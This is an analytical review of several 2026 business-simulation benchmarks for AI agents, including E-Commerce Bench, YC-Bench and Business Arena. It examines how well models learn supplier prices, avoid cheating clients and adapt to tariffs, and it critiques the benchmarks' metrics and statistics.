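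So if two agents pay different prices to the same supplier, the cause is almost certainly something the agents did. The wording of suppliers' messages and the delivery times they advertise can still vary, but these are small exceptions. One run isn't enough to judge a model, because its behavior varies a lot between runs. In the same world, Qwen3.7-Max finished one year-long run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. Each model therefore got five runs.

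### From prices to a learning score

To compare cheap and expensive items, Fan and colleagues convert each price into a position within the bargaining range. If the agent pays p_t on its t-th purchase of an item from one supplier, c is the floor and v the reference price, the position is

π_t = (p_t − c) / (v − c).

A position of 0 means the agent paid the floor, and 1 means it paid the full reference price. Anything outside that range counts as 0 or 1. For every purchase after the first, the overpayment is the distance above the best position the agent had already won:

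overpayment_t = max(0, π_t − min(π_1, …, π_{t−1})).

The maximum keeps the overpayment from falling below zero, so a purchase at a new record-low price counts as zero. That price then sets a stricter standard for later purchases.

Suppose an item has a floor of ¥100 and a reference price of ¥200, and the agent buys it at ¥120, then ¥140, then ¥150. The positions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The agent overpays by 0.2 on the second purchase and 0.3 on the third, an average of 0.25.

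An agent whose prices vary a lot will have a large overpayment in almost any order, so the measure compares this 0.25 with what the same three prices would give in random order:

| Order of the three prices | Overpayment, 2nd purchase | Overpayment, 3rd purchase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 (actual) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
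| 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six averages have a mean of 0.133. Dividing 0.25 by this mean gives the agent's AnchorRatio, 1.875. If the agent had bought at the same prices in the opposite order, from ¥150 down to ¥120, its ratio would have been 0. A ratio of 1 means the order of the prices was no better or worse than chance.

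In the benchmark, the calculation pools all repeat purchases from honest suppliers in a run and uses 400 random shuffles instead of listing every possible ordering. A model's score is the average ratio over its runs.

### Later orders cost more

The 90 runs contain 8,647 repeat purchases. Only two of the 18 models score below 1, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview at 0.834 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.918. The median is 1.369, and Qwen3.5-Plus has the worst score, 1.860.

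The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 (1.043) are within the range that random shuffling would produce. So prices clearly improved with experience for one model, showed no clear pattern for two, and clearly got worse for 15. The results don't include any of the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models that lead Vending-Bench 2, so the newest models may do better.

An agent with no memory should score about 1, because it would start every negotiation from scratch. Surprisingly, the 15 agents did worse.

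A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Fan and colleagues split each run's negotiations with honest suppliers into an earlier and a later half, and calculated the share of the bargaining range the agent kept in each. Sixteen of the 18 models kept less in the later half, 15 of them by between 4 and 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 improved by about one point and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview by about a tenth of a point.

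One negotiation between GPT-5.6 Sol and the supplier Ridge Express shows how an agent can overpay even when it remembers the old price. By day 83, Sol had bought the pills several times at close to the floor. It offered ¥102, and Ridge Express asked for ¥131.44. Sol replied, correctly, that its last 50 units had cost ¥103.11, and offered the same again. Ridge Express came down to ¥118.92. Sol raised its offer to ¥110 and called that final, but then accepted a counteroffer of ¥116.74. It did not get the old price again that year.

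Sol had recorded the old price and retrieved it at the right moment, but did not insist on it. The floor was still ¥101.27, so another message or two offering ¥103.11 would probably have closed the deal, although Sol had no way to determine that the floor was fixed.

### More deals with cheats late in the year

An agent can also learn to avoid suppliers that cheat. Three of the five scams happen during the negotiation. The supplier pushes a worthless membership fee, promises a discount on the next order, or invents a deadline, and the lowest price it will accept is higher than an honest supplier's. In the other two, the price is fair, but the supplier delivers only 60% to 70% of the goods or sends defective ones that customers return.

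For 17 of the 18 models, deals with cheats made up a larger share of all negotiations in the second half of the run than in the first. For GPT-5.6 Sol the share rose by 15 percentage points. The change varies a lot between runs of the same model, so the figures for individual models are unreliable, but it would be surprising for the share to rise for 17 models if they were learning to recognize cheats.

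Supplier closures may explain part of the drift. Every supplier goes out of business after 10 to 20 orders, and 192 did so over the 90 runs. When an agent has to replace a trusted supplier, the new one may be a cheat. But most of the deals with cheats were not accidents of that kind. Of 1,141 such deals, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same cheat at least twice.

One GPT-5.5 run shows why agents went back to suppliers that deliver less than was ordered. In October, the agent ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen from one such supplier, and the arrival notice listed 103. No message showed both numbers together, and the agent never compared them. It placed 17 orders with suppliers like this that year.

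The agent is harder to blame in the other case. It had bought 12 smartphones from a supplier of defective goods and sold four. It checked for returns, found none, and ordered 20 more at a slightly higher price. But returns take three to seven days to arrive, and four recent sales were far too few to judge by. Ten days later, half of the phones it had sold from the first batch were coming back.

Because of a flaw in the benchmark, an agent could in theory have avoided the cheats without any experience. Each supplier's e-mail address ends in a number, and within every product category the cheats have the highest numbers. No model seems to have exploited this, since the share of cheats among the suppliers each model contacted was about the same as in the whole list.

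### Prices and notes that agents rarely touch

The agents rarely revised their retail prices. Only 0.66% of their tool calls changed prices, and nine of the 18 models averaged fewer than three such calls a year. One call can change many prices, but these are still very few calls for a market with seasons, eight promotions and ten disruptive events.

In E-Commerce Bench, the capacity limits make the best price depend on how busy the day is, which wasn't the case in the vending machine simulation. If a category has capacity κ and its products would otherwise attract a total demand of D, the category limit reduces sales to Dκ/(κ + D). On one promotion Saturday, this limit cut sales of accessories to about a seventh of what demand alone would have given. Raising all accessory prices enough to put off a tenth of the demand would have reduced sales by less than 2%, so an agent that leaves its prices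 alone gives up the extra money from higher prices.

This would be hard for an agent to work out, though, because the capacity limits and customers' sensitivity to price are hidden. The agent sees only one sales figure per product each day, and season, events and promotions also affect it. E-Commerce Bench has no separate score for how well agents learn to set retail prices, so its best evidence, like Vending-Bench's, is about buying.

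Agents used their memory notes in 2.1% of calls. Qwen3.5-Plus, which had the worst AnchorRatio, never used them. But agents that used their notes more didn't generally learn better. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview made 38 calls to its notes per run and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 13, while Kimi K3 made 53 and scored 1.507. What an agent writes down and whether it acts on it probably matter more than how often it uses its notes.

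Of the agents' 2,180 searches of the catalogue and the supplier list, 746 exactly repeated an earlier search in the same run. Some of the repeats were sensible, for instance after a supplier had closed.

### The richest agent is not the best learner

GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1.43 million on average, with an AnchorRatio of 1.217. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the best ratio but earned less than a third as much.

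| Model | Average final assets | Share of bargaining range kept | Spending that went to cheats | AnchorRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 67% | 18.5% | 1.217 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 77% | 3.5% | 1.573 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 70% | 16.6% | 1.043 (three runs) |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 71% | 6.1% | 0.834 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 81% | 0.1% | 1.421 |
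| Gemini 3.5 Flash | ¥190,000 | 78% | 2.1% | 0.918 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 63% | 20.1% | 1.860 |

Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between assets and a good AnchorRatio is about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models.

The cost of stock still matters. For two sample products, buying at the floor price instead of the opening quote multiplied the profit per unit by 2.4 and 2.8. But Sol did a lot of business, making about 3,700 tool calls a year, more than any other model, and almost always keeping close to four stores open. It also charged high prices, which added about 4.5 percentage points to its return rate, but it still finished first. We can't tell from the final balance whether Sol learned during the year that customers would accept those prices or set them high from the start.

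Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, was the best haggler and lost almost nothing to cheats, yet its repeat orders got more expensive. When an agent gets excellent prices at the start, later prices can rise much further than they can fall.

### How much weight the AnchorRatio can bear

The shuffled comparison assumes that a supplier is equally hard to bargain with each time. This is nearly true because the floor stays the same, but each new negotiation starts from a newly drawn opening quote, which the published records don't include. The draws vary around the same average all year, so they make the scores noisier without pushing prices up. Somebody could probably reconstruct them, since the code is public and the draws depend only on the supplier, the item and the number of the negotiation.

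A more serious problem is that agents choose where to buy again. Suppose every negotiation ended at 0.4 or 0.6 on a coin toss, and an agent returned only to suppliers whose first price was 0.4, as any sensible shopper would. Its first price would then always be low, while the later ones would be a mixture. With five purchases per item, about the benchmark's average, its ratio would be 1.44, which would make it look like a bad learner even though it bargained equally well all year.

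Real agents don't select this strictly, but the effect could account for much of the median of 1.369. It can't easily explain why 16 models kept less of the bargaining range in the second half of the year, because that comparison includes suppliers the agent never went back to. So the decline is probably real, but the AnchorRatio probably exaggerates it. Leaving out the first purchase of each item would remove part of the bias. The bias also makes Qwen3.8-Max-Preview's 0.834 more impressive.

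The ratio is also a poor guide to how much money an agent loses. It gives an order of 10 units the same weight as an order of 1,000, and because it divides by the agent's own shuffled prices, it hides the size of the overpayments. Claude Fable 5's shuffled average is 0.023, so with a ratio of 1.573 it overpaid by roughly 0.036 of the bargaining range per repeat order. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview's shuffled average is 0.083, and it overpaid by about 0.069. On a packet of Ridge Express's pills, that is around ¥4 for Fable 5, which the ratio ranks as a poor learner, and ¥7 for Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which it ranks as the best. Fan and colleagues warn against ranking models by raw overpayment, because an agent whose prices hardly vary gets a low figure without remembering anything. That is reasonable for measuring learning, but a shop owner would still prefer Fable 5's smaller overpayments.

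All 90 runs took place in the same world, with the same suppliers, floors and calendar, so the comparison between models is fair. But five runs of a model show only how much its behavior varies in that world, not how it would do with other suppliers. Even within this world, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs, so a sixth run could well be above 1.

The only model with a clearly good score on E-Commerce Bench, Qwen3.8-Max, comes from the team that built the test. Alibaba used the benchmark to showcase the model at launch, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks...* (2026). The Qwen team attributes the model's ability to keep working through long tasks to training in many more simulated environments, including multi-day workflows. If some of these resembled an online shop, the model may have started the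 year already in the habit of quoting old prices. It would still have had to learn the prices themselves during the run.

The choice of measure also favored Qwen. Claude Opus 4.7 would have come first if the models had been ranked by the change between the two halves of the year. Fan and colleagues have a sound reason for preferring the AnchorRatio, because it clearly separates 53 of the 153 possible pairs of models, compared with 15 for the half-year measure. There is no sign that they rigged anything, and the public code lets others repeat the test. Until someone does, one good score on the developer's own benchmark is weak evidence that any current model learns to buy better.

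E-Commerce Bench has no human result to compare with. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a similar simulation of a year in online retail but without haggling, included human players. The best of its eight models finished with 27.3% of the human players' average net assets. People may be much better at remembering what they paid, or they may just run shops better.

The AnchorRatio also does not test whether agents cope with a changing market. An honest supplier's floor stays the same all year, so an agent only has to find a good price and stick to it. This is about the simplest thing an agent could learn about a market, so it is more worrying that most models fail to learn it. But success would not show that an agent could tell when an old price had gone out of date.

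Fan and colleagues suggest three possible causes but don't separate their effects. Eviction removes old prices from the context window, agents hardly use their notes, and the weights don't change during the run. All three would explain a ratio of about 1, since the agent would start each negotiation afresh, but not why prices get worse. Forgetting also can't fully explain the result, because the warehouse report lists what the agent paid for any goods still in stock. A simple experiment would be to print the agent's lowest past price next to each item in the supplier's catalogue. The problem would be memory if the agents then stopped overpaying, and bargaining if they still accepted ¥116.74 with ¥103.11 listed beside the item.

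## YC-Bench: learning which customers to refuse

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a start-up whose main challenge is telling good clients from bad ones, whereas cheating suppliers were one problem among many in E-Commerce Bench. The agent runs a small firm that does contract work for six clients. About a third of them inflate a job after the agent has accepted it. The agent can't identify these clients from the job listings, so it has to learn who they are from how its own jobs turn out.

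### A firm with eight employees and six clients

The agent starts with $200,000 and has to keep the firm going for one simulated year. It browses a list of jobs, accepts one, assigns employees and moves the clock forward. A job finished on time earns money and prestige, and prestige gives the firm access to better-paid work. If a job is late, the firm earns nothing and pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward. The agent can't hire or fire anyone. With the default mix of junior and senior staff, wages start at about $47,000 a month, so the firm can last a little over four months without income. Each completed job also raises the wages of everyone who worked on it by 1%.

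An average job takes 900 units of work and has a deadline of seven days. The eight employees together complete about 320 units in a nine-hour day, so they can finish the job in under three days. A bad client at least triples the work, to 2,700 units or more. That takes more than eight working days, so the firm misses the deadline even if it works on nothing else.

The agent also gains by finding good clients. Each completed job builds trust with the client, and full trust halves the work on later jobs. About 30% of jobs are open only to firms the client already trusts. Because working for one client erodes trust with the others, the agent does better if it settles on one or two good clients early.

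The agent sees only its last 20 turns, where a turn is one message from the model plus the results of its commands. Claude Opus 4.6 took roughly 600 turns per run, so 20 turns cover about 3% of the year. The agent can also save notes, which the harness shows it on every turn. The harness therefore handles retrieval, one of the four steps from a market signal to a changed decision.

He and colleagues describe the notes as the only way to keep information that has left the context window. This is slightly overstated, because one command lists how many jobs have succeeded and failed for each client, and an agent that never wrote a note could still check that list before accepting a job. But the list doesn't show why a job failed. An agent that overloads its employees will miss deadlines for good clients too, which makes all six clients look bad. The jump in the amount of work just after the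 agent accepts a job is a clearer signal, but the agent itself has to compare the amounts before and after.

### Most runs had no blacklist

He and colleagues tested 12 models, with three runs each.

| Model | Average final funds | Note updates per 100 turns | Average jobs in progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,270,000 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1,210,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1,000,000 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
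| Kimi-K2.5 | $409,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $203,000 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $138,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | $91,000 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $39,000 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 or $25,000 (two published figures) | 0.4 | 1.5 |

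Half of the models finished below their starting capital, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite roughly broke even. The baseline, a program that picks jobs greedily and keeps no notes, went bankrupt every time, so it is easy to beat. A program that dropped any client after two failed jobs would be a more useful baseline, because it would show how well a business can do with simple bookkeeping alone.

The gap between the leaders and the rest opened within about 60 days. By then, the top models were concentrating on one or two clients.

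Bad clients offer 32% of the jobs on the market. Half of the models took at least that share of their jobs from bad clients, so they avoided them no better than if they had picked jobs at random. The top three models took jobs from bad clients at a quarter of the rate of the next best model. In two thirds of the runs, the agent's notes never mentioned blacklisting a bad client. Lists of clients to favor were even rarer, appearing in 6 of the 30 runs whose notes He et al. classified.

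He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to bad clients that the agent failed to detect. The exact figure is doubtful, because they published two sets of figures for the models' bankrupt runs, totaling 10 and 14. No whole number of runs out of either total gives 47%. Adding the baseline's three bankruptcies to the larger total makes 17, and 8 out of 17 is 47%.

### From noticing to acting

He and colleagues looked closely at four models, which ran into trouble at different points.

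Gemini 3 Flash rarely inspected a job and wrote only about two notes per run. It repeated four commands: accept a job, assign all eight employees, start work, advance the clock. It accepted 12 jobs from bad clients and failed all of them. If each one kept the staff busy until a deadline at least a week away, the 12 jobs took up at least 12 weeks. Still, like the hypothetical shop that charged $3 all year, Flash did fairly well with a fixed routine. It never went bankrupt and came fifth, because putting everyone on one job at a time gets ordinary work done well before the deadline.

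Grok 4.20 wrote down the right diagnosis but didn't act on it. Its notes included "Runway down to 1 month" and "Avoid Equinox" (a client). But it left a job it had accepted in March unfinished for 81 days, without cancelling it, until the firm went bankrupt. With six days of money left, it also accepted a job from Vanguard ML, a client whose jobs it had always failed. The Vanguard job is weaker evidence of a failure to act, because the warning in its notes was about a different client. Grok may not have looked up its record with Vanguard.

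In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a correct rule for accepting jobs and broke it on the next turn. On turn 7, it noted that the work a job required, divided by the employees' combined hourly output, must be less than the hours before the deadline. It also set itself a rule of doing one job at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. Over the whole run, it averaged 7.2 jobs at once, with a peak of 16.

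Running many jobs at once hurt Sonnet badly because employees split their time between them. All eight employees can finish two average jobs in under six days, but if they work on seven, each job takes almost 20 days. Of Sonnet's 17 failed jobs, seven would have succeeded with the full staff, and three had employees poorly suited to the work. Only two came from returning to bad clients, a pattern Sonnet never recorded. It also stopped updating its notes early, so they still listed a balance of $152,000 when the firm was $3,000 in debt.

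He and colleagues see this as a gap between reasoning and execution, but their own instructions to the agent may be partly responsible. The agent sees them on every turn, and they include the line "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". Sonnet's rule contradicted that advice, yet Sonnet then followed the advice much too far. Opus 4.6 had the same instructions and still decided to work on one job at a time, and it mostly kept the number of concurrent jobs low. Adapting to a market sometimes means departing from the owner's advice, and a model may be reluctant to do that even if its memory and reasoning are fine.

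Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to learning its market. It rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. For roughly the first ten turns, it mainly used its completed jobs to work out how the simulation behaved. It settled on its rules by about turn 20 and flagged the bad clients by about turn 25. For the rest of the year, it tracked its success rate with each client and used those rates to choose jobs that required trust. It inspected jobs about 155 times per run, slightly more than once per job accepted.

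The top models noticed that certain clients' jobs grew after they accepted them, wrote a rule against working for those clients, and took few such jobs over the year. This fits the definition of adaptation well, and it is better evidence of learning about customers than anything from Vending-Bench or E-Commerce Bench, where the best examples concern suppliers.

Even Opus accepted a job from a client on its own blacklist, in August of a run that ended with $750,000. It probably hadn't forgotten the blacklist, since the harness shows the notes on every turn. In the second half of that run, Opus also failed nine jobs from honest clients as it took on harder, more prestigious work, so the blacklisted client's job was not the main reason for the poor result.

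### A longer history soon made results worse

YC-Bench tested four models that could see their last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns, with three runs for each setting. Three of the models did best with 30 turns. GPT-5.4 Mini finished with 123% more money than it did with 20 turns, and Gemini 3 Flash with 27% more. Their results fell sharply with longer histories, which should have helped if agents fail because they forget.

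GPT-5.4 did best with 20 turns. With 30, it issued fewer commands per turn and never learned to accept a job, assign employees and start work in a single step. It completed less than 40% as much work as it did with 20.

He and colleagues suggest that a longer history reduces agents' activity faster than it improves their decisions. That would explain GPT-5.4's result, but three runs per setting are too few to be sure of the general pattern. At least one of GPT-5.4 Mini's three runs with 20 turns ended in bankruptcy, and the average was so low that avoiding a single bankruptcy could easily double it.

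The result also seems to conflict with *EdgeBench*, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with a larger context window. But *EdgeBench* used a newer model and much longer tasks, and an agent probably gains more from rereading its earlier work on a piece of software than from rereading dozens of routine turns spent accepting jobs. In YC-Bench, the agent needs little from its history beyond a short list of clients to avoid.

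### Did the notes make the difference?

He and colleagues call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. The top three models took more notes than most, but note-taking and final funds are only loosely related. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between note updates per 100 turns and final funds is about 0.66. Among the nine models outside the top three it is about 0.33, which could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.6 updated its notes more often than GLM-5 and finished with less than a tenth as much money, while Kimi-K2.5 wrote very little and came fourth.

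He and colleagues also didn't vary whether agents could take notes, so they can't show that the notes caused the success. A stronger model may take more notes and also choose better jobs for other reasons. Running GLM-5 twenty times with notes and twenty times without would test this for about $300, at $7.62 per run.

In a related experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLoopEvolve*, used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and changed the written rules for how it observes, plans, uses its memory, checks its work, recovers from failures and decides when to stop. They ran each version of the rules three times, again with a history of 20 turns.

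| Rules | Average final funds | Runs that lasted the year |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | $518,000 | 1 of 3 |
| A fixed set of starting rules | $366,000 | 1 of 3 |
| The starting rules, revised during the year | $879,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Rules improved before the year began, then fixed | $975,000 | 3 of 3 |

The same model apparently does much better with good working rules, although three runs per version is again a small sample. Only some of the rules concern memory, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of notes.

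It also isn't a test of an agent learning on its own during a run. During the year, a language model proposed new rules and the software compared them with the old ones in separate trials. These trials used 29.8 million tokens, compared with 34.7 million for running the business. The owner of a real firm can't repeat a month under identical conditions to see which rules work better. The best result came from rules that were ready before the year began, so the agent didn't learn them while running the business.

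### An easy lesson that stays true

YC-Bench gives agents a good deal of help. Its instructions warn that "Not all clients are reliable", tell agents to check each client's history for failures, and advise them to write reusable rules. Without this help, an agent might take much longer to suspect a client. The warning also makes the agents' failures more striking, because in most runs the agent kept no blacklist even though it had been told what to look for.

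The agent also has little to learn. It has to identify about two bad clients out of six, and they stay bad all year. A correct blacklist never goes out of date, so YC-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can drop a belief that used to be true. *FM-Bench* (2026), a newer management simulation, similarly criticizes YC-Bench and other business simulations because their environments don't adapt to counter the agent. A real client who kept getting refused might behave honestly for a while, or return under another name.

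The 12 models are also from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably do better. According to *Qwen3.7*, Alibaba Cloud's May 2026 announcement of the model, Qwen3.7-Max completed 237 jobs and earned $2.08 million in total revenue, compared with $1.05 million for Qwen3.6-Plus and $352,000 for Qwen3.5-Plus. These figures aren't directly comparable with the final funds that He and colleagues report, because revenue is counted before wages. A year's wages for the default staff are about $560,000 even without raises, so Qwen3.7-Max probably finished with no more than about $1.7 million. With raises for 237 completed jobs, it could have been a lot less.

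Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.7-Max identified the bad clients, blacklisted them and recovered from mid-year crises. The company had trained the model on long survival games to improve how it forms hypotheses and adjusts its strategy, though it says that none of its test environments were part of the training. This training may well have taught the model to be suspicious of clients and to keep a blacklist. But unless the model had seen the same simulated firms before, it must have learned during the run which of the six clients to blacklist.

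## Business Arena: reacting to tariffs, rumours and unsold stock

In Business Arena, which Pan and colleagues published in August 2026, tariffs, wholesale prices, demand and rivals' prices all change during the run, so a plan that made money in the first week can lose money in the third. An agent therefore has to keep learning throughout the run, whereas in YC-Bench a correct list of bad clients stays correct all year.

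### A wholesale shop that trades across borders

The agent starts with $80,000 and, after a set-up phase, trades for 30 simulated days. It buys goods from suppliers and sells them to buyers in several countries. The listings come from data on Alibaba.com, a wholesale marketplace, and include 965 offers from 831 suppliers for 135 products, with the suppliers' identities masked. The 30 days represent a year, so they include all the main shopping festivals, from the Spring Festival to Christmas. The simulation moves to the next day when the agent decides it has finished the day's work. The agent can keep notes and files, and write programs to handle routine jobs.

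A sale makes money only if the price exceeds the landed cost, which is the supplier's price plus freight, tariffs, permits and selling fees. Suppose a product costs $10, freight is $3 and the tariff is 10% of the supplier's price. Ignoring permits and fees, the landed cost is $14, and a price of $18 leaves $4. If the tariff rises to 60%, the landed cost becomes $19 and every sale at the old price loses $1.

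Sixty scripted sellers compete with the agent. Most revise their prices daily, each by a fixed rule. One type aims for 95% of the median competing price, another charges three times its costs, and a third offers deep discounts until it has 50 orders. These rules never change, so an agent could in principle learn to predict its rivals.

The agent also gets early signs of market events, such as a surge in demand. Some are false, but the agent can check them against other public information before it buys stock. If it sells without a required permit, it is fined at least $500, and the fine rises with each violation to at least $2,500.

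The final score is cash, plus 97% of the money customers still owe, plus 85% of what the unsold stock cost, minus debts.

### Tracing money back to decisions

Pan and colleagues' software traces each gain or loss through the recorded transactions to the purchase, price or reply that produced it. This separates the effects of decisions that the final balance combines. In one run, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the full cost of getting a product to Brazil and earned a margin of 31.5%, but it underestimated the delivery cost of another product and had a margin of −37.0%.

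However, tracing can't show what the agent would have earned if it had decided differently. Finding that out requires restarting the run from a saved state. Pan and colleagues' harness saves the exact text in the model's context, its files and the state of the market, so an experimenter can swap in another action, another model or a fixed program. *CEO Arena* (2026), a simulated market of eight companies, makes a coarser comparison. It replaces an agent with a reference policy in the same company and economic conditions, which measures the value of the whole agent rather than of one decision.

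In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues used their method for search. They ran Qwen 3.8 Max three times from each saved state for five days, kept the two best shops, and repeated this until day 30. The final shop was worth $108,878. When they picked the best shops every day instead, the result was $93,111, no better than the best of six ordinary runs ($93,268). All three methods used 180 simulated days.

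Pan and colleagues conclude that one day is too short to judge a decision, because goods have to arrive and sell first. This is plausible, and it would make learning harder, since an agent that judges Monday's purchase on Tuesday may draw the wrong lesson. But ordinary runs of this model have a standard deviation of around $51,000, so a difference of $16,000 between single searches may be luck. Pan and colleagues haven't published the kind of experiment that would best test adaptation, such as continuing a run with and without the news of a tariff.

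### Fifteen models and a better program

Each of 15 models ran the shop ten times in the same simulated world. The table shows ten of the models. The last column is Pan and colleagues' measure of how often an agent refreshes information that may have changed, such as tariffs and events.

| Model | Average final net worth | Runs that kept the $80,000 | Checks on changing information |
|---|---|---|---|
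| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 9 of 10 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 10 of 10 | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 10 of 10 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | 10 of 10 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | 10 of 10 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | 3 of 10 | 7% |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | 1 of 10 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | 1 of 10 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 0 of 10 | 4% |

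Across all 15 models, 51% of runs lost money. The order of the top three models is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. The test included no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

Models that check more often tend to earn more, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, but the winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked rarely. It wrote a program that calculated the landed cost for each country and undercut visible competitors only if that left a margin of at least 15%. The program changes prices whenever costs or rivals' prices change, but its strategy stays the same. This may be a good way to run a shop, but the price changes alone don't show that the agent learned anything. The same model came tenth of 12 in YC-Bench, where it had to learn which clients to refuse.

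For comparison, Pan and colleagues ran several expert-written programs that used only the information available to the agents. The best one finished with $436,195, more than twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's average. It estimates how good an opportunity each combination of product and country is, and revises the estimate as sales come in. Early on, it spreads its money over many small trials. Later, it puts more into the products that sell and pauses the rest, and near the end it turns stock back into cash.

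The updating may not explain the whole gap, because the strategy also differs from the models in other ways. It bought 52 products, compared with 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and earned a margin of 73% per order rather than 52%. Variety alone can't explain its success, since another expert program bought 48 products and finished with only $127,000, though that program also charged less and reinvested its money less often. Whoever wrote the best program probably also knew a good deal about how this market works in general, which a model has to find out. Running the same program with its estimates frozen after the first day would show how much the updating contributes.

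A program can also beat the models without learning what to charge. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a program with fixed prices finished ahead of every model at running a simulated software company whose customers and competitor keep changing.

### How a running estimate of demand works

Pan and colleagues describe their strategy's updates in words, but there is a standard formula for this kind of problem. The seller starts with a guess of m sales a day and decides how many days of real sales that guess is worth, w. After selling S units in n days, its new estimate is

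(w · m + S) / (w + n).

Suppose the seller expects to sell 4 units a day in both the United States and Brazil, and counts that guess as five days of sales. In the first five days it sells 50 units in the United States and 5 in Brazil. The estimate for the United States rises to (20 + 50)/10 = 7 a day, and the one for Brazil falls to (20 + 5)/10 = 2.5, so the seller sends more of its next order to the United States. If sales there stay at 10 a day for another five days, the estimate reaches 8.

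The first guess matters less as sales accumulate, and one lucky day can't move the estimate far. The seller only needs to remember total sales and the number of days. Those two numbers for each product and country would fit easily in an agent's notes.

In a changing market, the formula has to give older data less weight. After 20 days at 10 sales a day, the American estimate is 8.8. If a tariff then cuts sales to 2 a day, the estimate is still 7.7 five days later, and a seller that relies on it will order far too much. If the seller cuts the weight of everything from before the tariff to a tenth, the estimate falls to 4.3 in the same five days. But a seller that does this after every piece of news will be guessing from a few days of sales, so it has to judge which news is important.

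The same approach works when the seller is unsure about more than one thing. The retailer in *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) doesn't know how strong demand is or how much its advertising clicks will cost. It starts with a probability for each combination of demand and click cost, and revises these probabilities after each selling season. Its task is easier than the one in Business Arena because the true combination never changes.

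Language models are not very good at this kind of updating when they don't use code. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' belief updates in strategic games match probability theory less closely as the interaction goes on. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), where models chose what to try next in optimization problems, no language-model set-up reached the average result of the best statistical model. The language models overreacted to new data rather than clinging to their first beliefs. An agent in Business Arena could avoid both problems by writing a short program to do the arithmetic, but none of the model-written programs that Pan and colleagues describe keeps a running estimate of demand.

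### Tariffs, fines and a shop without cash

In one run, a tariff shock hit sales to the United States. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, included it in its prices for each country, and stopped selling to American buyers. It later resumed those sales on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff, and the order that Pan and colleagues link to this decision earned $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 faced the same shock but charged one price in all markets and left shipping and tariffs out of its minimum price. It resumed sales to the United States without checking the rate, and the order they link to that decision lost $34.

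Flash noticed the change, revised its terms and made money under the new conditions, so this looks like adaptation. Measuring what the adaptation was worth would require continuing Flash's run from the day of the shock with the old prices. Flash might have earned nearly as much that way, or lost money, and the $2,170 difference between the two orders doesn't show which. MiniMax's $34 also understates its problem. In another trace, it recognized that costs differ between countries but still gave each product a single price everywhere, so 98 of its 142 orders sold below landed cost.

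GPT-5.5's best example came much later in a run. By day 19, it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, including two products that hardly anyone was buying. It stopped the program it had been using, sold off the slow goods and paused its advertising. It then wrote a recovery program that raised prices to a safe margin and made export buyers pay freight and tariffs.

This was a real change of strategy in response to sales, but an empty bank account is an obvious signal, and the evidence of slow sales must have been there for days. The simulation also makes this kind of recovery easy. The agent can turn stock into cash at any time for 85% of what it cost, which is also how unsold stock is valued at the end. Clearing out goods that won't sell therefore doesn't lower the final score, and it saves a daily storage charge of 0.5% of their value. A real shop with $90,000 of the wrong goods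 might not find a buyer at anything like that price. Pan and colleagues don't give this run's final balance, but all ten of GPT-5.5's leaderboard runs finished above $80,000.

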